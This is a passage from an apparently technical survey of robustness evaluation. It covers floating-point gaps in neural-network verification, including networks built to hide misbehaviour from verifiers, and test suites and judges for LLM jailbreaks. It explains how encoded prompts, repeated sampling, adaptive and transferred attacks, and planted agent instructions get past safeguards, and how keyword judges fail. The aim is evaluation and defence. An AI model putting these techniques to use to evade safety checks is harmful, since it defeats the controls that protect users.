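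Rounding can put an attack's result slightly outside the allowed input region. In 32-bit arithmetic, the closest number to 0.6 is about 0.60000002, so an attack that clips a pixel to an upper bound of 0.6 may return a value just above it. To be safe, the attack should round towards the inside of the region.

Borderline outputs get full points because the tool may have computed a slightly negative score where ONNX Runtime gets a slightly positive one. They can't count against a tool that claims a proof, so the tool that reports a borderline output and the tool that claims a proof can both earn points for contradictory answers. Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise. Fixing the software version makes the verdict repeatable, but a different version might put the same input in a different class.

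### When the proof and the running model disagree

Most verifiers analyze an ideal network that computes with real numbers, while the deployed network rounds after every operation. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show the difference with the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 1. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so the result is 0, while 64-bit arithmetic gives 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 even in 32-bit arithmetic.

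Suppose a network's last layer computes this sum and a rule requires the output to be positive. A verifier can correctly prove that the network satisfies the rule in exact arithmetic, but the 32-bit version will violate it every time. On a graphics card that varies the order of additions, the violation might appear only sometimes.

Szász and colleagues built networks in which such differences trigger hidden bad behavior. The networks behave well in their ideal version but badly on hardware with a certain precision or order of operations. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks. Exact arithmetic would not help, because the verifier would still be checking the ideal network.

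In an ordinary network, rounding should matter only when the score is very close to zero. The small network's lowest score of 0.05 is far larger than any rounding error in such a short calculation. A tester can therefore use the verifier to prove a margin larger than the expected error, although this does not protect against a network designed to amplify rounding errors. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) suggests quantised networks as another solution, since whole-number arithmetic avoids these errors.

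VNN-LIB 2.0 at least makes the gap between the ideal network and the deployed one explicit. A query can use the special number type `real`, which lets the verifier treat the network's arithmetic as exact, though the result may not hold for the deployed version. Otherwise, the verifier is supposed to use the network's actual number types. This is difficult to enforce because ONNX does not formally define what its operations compute.

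### SoundnessBench

A verifier can also be wrong because of a programming error, and if no other tool can confirm or refute a proof it claims, users can't tell whether the proof is correct. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) solves this by training networks with counterexamples planted in them. Zimmermann and colleagues planted adversarial examples to find weak attacks, but these counterexamples must be so hard to find that attacks fail and the verifier has to rely on its own proof method.

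Training pushes the network to get each planted input wrong by a small margin and to resist PGD everywhere else. Each new perturbation tends to undo what the network learned from earlier ones, so training also reuses the perturbations from the last 300 passes through the data. The researchers then attacked each image with AutoAttack and with 1,000 restarts of PGD, each of 5,000 steps. They kept only the planted inputs that these attacks missed, which left 206 across 26 small networks. Robust accuracy measured with these attacks would be 100% on those 206 problems, although the true figure is zero.

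The planted inputs exposed false proofs by three of the four verifiers tested:

| Verifier | Network type | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | average pooling | all 10 problems on two networks |
| NeuralSAT | average pooling | all 10 problems on the same two networks |
| Marabou (2023 version) | tanh | all 10 on one network |
| Marabou (2023 version) | vision transformer | 19 of 20 |

The α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT figures are for the versions that split on hidden units. The versions that split the input region made fewer errors. PyRAT made no errors, though it could not run the transformers.

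α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed together because both use a library called auto_LiRPA to compute bounds. It assumed that a pooling layer moves by exactly the width of its window, and it gave wrong bounds without warning when that was not the case. The developers have since fixed it. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share code. An architecture can also trigger a bug that never appears on other networks, so a verifier's good record on ReLU networks says little about its reliability on transformers.

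VNN-COMP 2026 included 60 problems inspired by SoundnessBench. SuperSimple's PGD attack found no counterexamples, while Vibecheck found 39 and α,β-CROWN found 45. α,β-CROWN settled the most problems but gave one wrong answer, which put it second to Vibecheck. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers.

### Reusing a proof after the model changes

Like an attack score, a proof applies to only one set of weights, and it covers one property and one input region. Repeating the whole verification after every change to the model can be slow, so researchers have looked for parts of the earlier work they can reuse.

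Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, save the final list of cases from branch-and-bound because a slightly changed network with the same architecture usually needs similar cases. Their tool, IVAN, computes new bounds for each saved case and splits further only where a bound fails. It also drops splits that did little to help the original proof.

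In the small network above, suppose retraining lowers the constant from 0.25 to 0.22. The three final cases now give a lowest score of 0.02, so the proof still works and takes three bound calculations instead of five. If the constant falls to 0.19, the lowest score is −0.01 and the new model has a counterexample. IVAN would still find it, because it reuses the case splits from the old proof but recalculates the bounds. On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as starting from scratch on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and 3.8 times as fast on ACAS Xu.

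A developer can also compare the two models directly. If a verifier proves that their scores never differ by more than 0.02 within the region, and the old model's score was at least 0.05, the new score is at least 0.03. VNN-LIB 2.0 can express this comparison with `isomorphic-to`. The comparison helps only if the difference in scores is small relative to the old model's margin.

Other methods reuse work between questions about the same network. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) records combinations of "on" and "off" units that the verifier has ruled out. These combinations remain ruled out when the next question is narrower, such as one with a smaller perturbation budget around the same image. Reusing them made the Marabou verifier up to 1.9 times as fast.

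Templates are another option. The verifier saves a box of values at some middle layer and proves that everything inside it leads to the right answer. If a later question about the same image produces a box that fits inside the saved one, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, give a formula for the gain, which simplifies to

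speed-up = 1 / (1 + overhead − match rate × share of layers skipped)

In a seven-layer network with a template after layer 2 and an overhead of 10%, verification is about 1.23 times as fast if 40% of the questions match. If only 10% match, it is slightly slower than without templates.

The match rate varied widely with the network and how it was trained. A template must allow for every unit that could be either on or off in any of the questions it covers. If those units differ a lot between questions, the template becomes too loose to prove anything. Das and colleagues' tool, FastCert, first tries a small sample of questions and skips templates if they are unlikely to help. It was 1.13 times as fast on average as the earlier template method, which was sometimes slower than using no templates.

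## Robustness test suites for language models

A chatbot's responses are harder to score than an image classifier's because they are free text and can't simply be compared with a correct label. If a user asks for help with a phishing website, the chatbot may refuse, comply, or give a warning followed by half of the instructions, and the tester has to decide which of these count as failures. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe response under attack.

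There is no obvious norm for limiting changes to a prompt. Two prompts can mean the same thing without sharing a word, and changing one word can make a harmful request harmless. Most of these test suites therefore let the attacker send any text and mainly limit the number of attempts. A success rate reported without that number is as hard to interpret as robust accuracy reported without ε.

### What the tested system includes

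A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score called a logit for every possible next token. The software divides the logits by a setting called the temperature, and softmax then turns the results into probabilities. With logits of 10, 8 and 3, the first token has a probability of 0.88 at temperature 1 and 0.72 at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the software always picks the token with the highest logit. At any higher temperature, the same prompt can get a refusal on one run and a full answer on the next.

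A model's response also depends on the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, and on the chat template, which marks where each message begins and ends. Many products add filters before or after the model. Some give the model tools, such as access to email, so an attack can cause harmful actions as well as harmful text. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of model security, cites a test in which an older GPT-4 agent followed instructions planted in its working material 24% of the time.

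A model's weights alone don't identify the system being tested. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) gives one small model 100 different system prompts, treats each pairing of model and prompt as a separate variant, and runs 2,622 attack prompts on every variant. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions.) Published results rarely contain enough detail to tell such variants apart. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, model providers disclose settings such as temperature less than 25% of the time.

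### Four toolkits and their parts

The toolkits for language models have roughly the same parts as those for images:

| | Connection to the model | Attack | Test for success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextAttack | model wrapper | transformation and search method, within constraints | goal function | share of inputs attacked successfully |
| garak | generator | probe, sometimes with a "buff" that rewrites prompts | detector | evaluator, which gives a pass rate for each probe and detector |
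| PyRIT | target | attack, with converters that transform prompts | scorer | saved scores and attack results |
| HarmBench | standard evaluation pipeline | 18 methods in the first release | trained classifier | attack success rate |

TextAttack is the closest to CleverHans and Foolbox because it mostly attacks text classifiers, whose inputs have a correct label. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) rebuilt 16 published attacks in *TextAttack* from interchangeable parts. In an attack on a film review classifier, the transformation might swap words for synonyms, the search method chooses which words to swap, and the goal is to change the predicted label from "positive" to "negative". The constraints take the place of ε by rejecting changes that alter the meaning too much. Whether a swap keeps the meaning is a judgement, so testers who set different constraints are using different threat models.

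garak, from NVIDIA, is a scanner for chatbots and the applications around them. Version 0.18.0 has more than 190 probes and by default collects five responses to each prompt, according to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*. It also offers a summary score from 1 to 5, but its documentation warns that "No garak score is stable over time" and that users should compare scores only between runs with the same version and configuration. The same model will probably score worse on a newer version (garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation*). A second kind of score compares the model with a set of recent models, and garak's developers acknowledge that updating this set makes runs harder to compare.

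Microsoft's *PyRIT*, now at version 1.2.1, is a more flexible framework for building attacks, including conversations in which each message depends on the last reply. It also has a command-line scanner for repeatable tests. PyRIT's scorer can do more than the success check in an image toolkit because it gives the attack feedback during the run. An attack that uses this feedback may learn to fool the scorer instead of the model.

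HarmBench standardises both the harmful requests and the test procedure. *HarmBench* (2024) compared 18 attack methods on 33 models to give developers of new attacks and defences common results for comparison. Researchers still use its requests in 2026, but often with newer attacks and judges, so "HarmBench" results in two papers may come from quite different tests.

### Judges

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) measured how much a score changes when only the judge changes. They ran 25 of garak's attack categories on three models at temperature 0, then scored the same responses with garak's detectors and with a language model. Most of the detectors follow fixed rules, such as looking for refusal phrases. The two methods disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 categories and on more than half in six. In one category, which tests whether the model accepts false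 claims, they disagreed on 97%.

A third language model then rechecked the responses in those 22 categories. garak's detectors matched its labels 72% of the time and the language-model judge 89%, although the detectors did better in four categories. The third model's labels could also be wrong. They matched a person's labels on 93% of 200 responses, but that person was the paper's first author. Even so, replacing the few worst detectors, one of the cheapest improvements, looks worthwhile because it raised accuracy to 81.9% and added $0.15 to the cost of a scan.

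Fixed scoring rules, such as keyword matching, can badly misjudge a whole class of attacks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three open models. Attacks that put the request in a language with little training data had an average success rate of 96.0% under keyword matching and 2.7% under a language-model judge. This is probably because the keyword list contains English refusals, so any reply in another language counts as a success.

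Language-model judges can also be unreliable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges, including HarmBench's classifier, with 6,642 human labels of responses from four models under five attacks. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were only slightly more accurate than chance. Agreement among the judges did not guarantee a correct label, because on some requests they were nearly unanimous but wrong.

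The HarmBench classifier had agreed well with people in its original validation. It agreed less well on this later set partly because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Its accuracy over all responses must be higher. But the responses counted in an attack success rate are the flagged ones, and people rated only 1,437 of these 6,642 (22%) as harmful.

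A judge can also make two equally safe models look different. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the formula

expected measured rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Here α is the true rate of unsafe responses, TPR is the share of unsafe responses the judge catches, and FPR is the share of safe responses it wrongly flags. Suppose two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. If it catches 76% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 16% of safe ones on the first model, the measured rate is 46%. If it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the second, the measured rate is 60%. The judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this problem, so evaluators have to check its error rates separately for each model and each attack.

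A judge's false alarms matter most when the model rarely gives unsafe responses. If 1% of responses are unsafe, a judge that catches 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones would report an attack success rate of 5.9%, and about five out of six of the flagged responses would actually be safe.

### One attempt or a hundred

If each attempt has a 99% chance of a safe response and the attempts are independent, the chance that 100 attempts are all safe is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance of at least one unsafe response is therefore about 63%. For a failure rate of p and K attempts, it is

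1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

Independence is a reasonable assumption when the same system answers the same prompt in new conversations with fresh random numbers. It fails if the provider blocks users after several refusals, or at temperature 0, where repeated attempts give nearly the same response. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than the formula predicts.

The formula also needs the failure rate for each prompt. An average over prompts can give a very wrong answer, as these two imaginary models show:

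| | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1% on every prompt | 100% on one prompt in 100, 0% on the rest |
| Success rate with one attempt per prompt | 1% | 1% |
| Prompts with at least one failure in 100 attempts | 63% | 1% |

A test with one response per prompt cannot distinguish G from H. Applying the formula to the average rate gives the right answer for G but a figure that is far too high for H.

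Chouldechova and colleagues found a shift of this kind in real models. They sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 chat models and collected 49 responses to each request under each of 49 decoding settings. With one attempt, the success rate stayed at about 20% for all but the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. Higher temperatures had raised the success rate of many requests from practically zero to a small value, which hardly changes the average but makes at least one success in 49 attempts much more likely.

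These results undermine some published rankings of attacks. An earlier study reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, but it used the best of 392 responses to each request for its own method and only one response for the rival. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 392 attempts have a 98% chance of producing at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 plain requests, with no attack, to a Llama 2 model 50 times each at temperature 2.0, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In another study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on the same model, and most scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but any new attack that gets many attempts should have to beat simply repeating the plain request.

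Repeated attempts give the judge more chances to flag a safe response by mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, independently each time, a perfectly safe model has a 63% chance of failing a 100-attempt test. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that sampled up to 10,000 responses per request had the highest reported success rate in one comparison, but the lowest after a correction for false alarms. The correction is crude because it only multiplies the success rate by the share of flagged responses that people considered harmful. A better safeguard, which the paper recommends, is to collect several flagged responses per request before declaring a success.

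### Temperature, prompts and model versions

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured ordinary variation without any attack. He sent 876 plain harmful requests from HarmBench and another collection, AdvBench, to four open models, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A language model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the share of requests whose five responses did not all get the same label:

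| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

The labels vary even at temperature 0, probably because graphics cards round differently from run to run, as they do in image attacks. Qwen 2.5's five responses were identical for only 154 requests (17.6%). The judge also adds noise, since it gave different labels to identical responses for 9 of those 154 requests.

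For Llama 3.1, the label of a single response matched the majority label of five responses to the same request 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen uses such figures to recommend at least three responses per request when a test mixes temperatures. Three responses are enough to estimate a model's usual behaviour, but an attacker needs only one success. A request that gets an unsafe response one time in ten would nearly always be labelled safe by a majority vote. A tester needs 299 independent attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs 1% of the time.

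The newer Qwen model refused 92.5% of the time, compared with 81.3% for the older one, but its labels were no more consistent across the 20 runs of each request (27.7% of requests got mixed labels, compared with 26.3%). A developer who looked only at refusals would see a clear improvement and miss that an attacker who can try again would still find plenty of requests worth repeating.

The wording around a request can affect test results as much as the choice of model. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested three open models on five benchmarks for properties such as truthfulness and bias, varying the prompt template, decoding settings, number of worked examples and scoring method. On XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, changing only these settings could produce all six possible rankings of the three models, or five when the more unusual settings were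 excluded. Compressing the models from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers changed scores by a median of 1.7 percentage points and a maximum of 20.7.

When one model was run through three popular evaluation packages with nominally the same settings, its scores differed by up to 21.7 points on a truthfulness benchmark, mainly because the packages scored different things. None of these tests were adversarial, so the size of the effect may differ for jailbreaks. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) surveyed three years of jailbreak papers and found that only about 5% used statistical tests to check whether success rates depend on how the prompts are worded.

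### Saved prompts on other models

Some adversarial prompts transfer well between language models. In one early experiment, researchers optimised text on open models and then sent it to closed ones. *From Models to Services* reports success rates of 86.6% on GPT-3.5 and 46.9% on GPT-4, which shows how much the result depends on the target. Both models are several generations old, so the figures establish that transfer is possible but are weak evidence of how often it works now.

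*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) measures how much the rate of unsafe responses rises when plain requests are transformed into jailbreak attacks. Across the systems it tested, the rate rose by 7.57 percentage points, compared with 19.8 in version 0.5 of the benchmark. This smaller increase does not prove that models have become safer. When an attack fails to raise the measured rate, the model may have recognised the attack, but it may also have failed to interpret the transformed prompt, or the judge may have failed to interpret the response.

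A weak model can pass a robustness test because it doesn't understand the attack. If a prompt hides a request in an unusual encoding, a model that cannot decode it will give a harmless reply rather than a refusal. A more capable model can decode the request and will answer it unless its safety training covers that encoding. NVIDIA gives an old example from garak, in which ChatGPT was much more vulnerable to encoded prompts than an earlier, weaker GPT-3 model. Replaying saved prompts after an upgrade can therefore reveal new failures, even if the old model passed every test.

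Fixed prompt sets are most useful for regression testing between versions of a model. They take little compute to run, every version gets the same questions, and a confirmed unsafe response is a real failure whichever model the prompt was written for. The tester should keep the system prompt, temperature, number of attempts and judge the same, or change only one of them at a time. Including harmless requests also helps, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones.

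The requests in a test suite need checking because some may be harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts and found questions such as how to use adult dating apps. Complying would clearly break the relevant policy for only one of the ten prompts in the set's political activities category. A high success rate on such a set reflects the choice of prompts more than the model's robustness.

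As with images, passing a fixed set of prompts is weak evidence of robustness. *From Models to Services* reports that simple adaptive attacks succeed almost every time on many safety-trained models. garak and PyRIT both include attacks that write each new prompt in response to the model's last answer. These attacks find more failures, but each model gets different prompts, so a difference between two models' scores may be partly due to chance variation in the attack.

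Saving the responses is at least as useful as saving the prompts. garak's run report records the model's settings, every prompt, every response and every score (garak's *going further*). When a better judge becomes available, a tester can rescore the saved responses without running the model again, even if the provider has since withdrawn that version.
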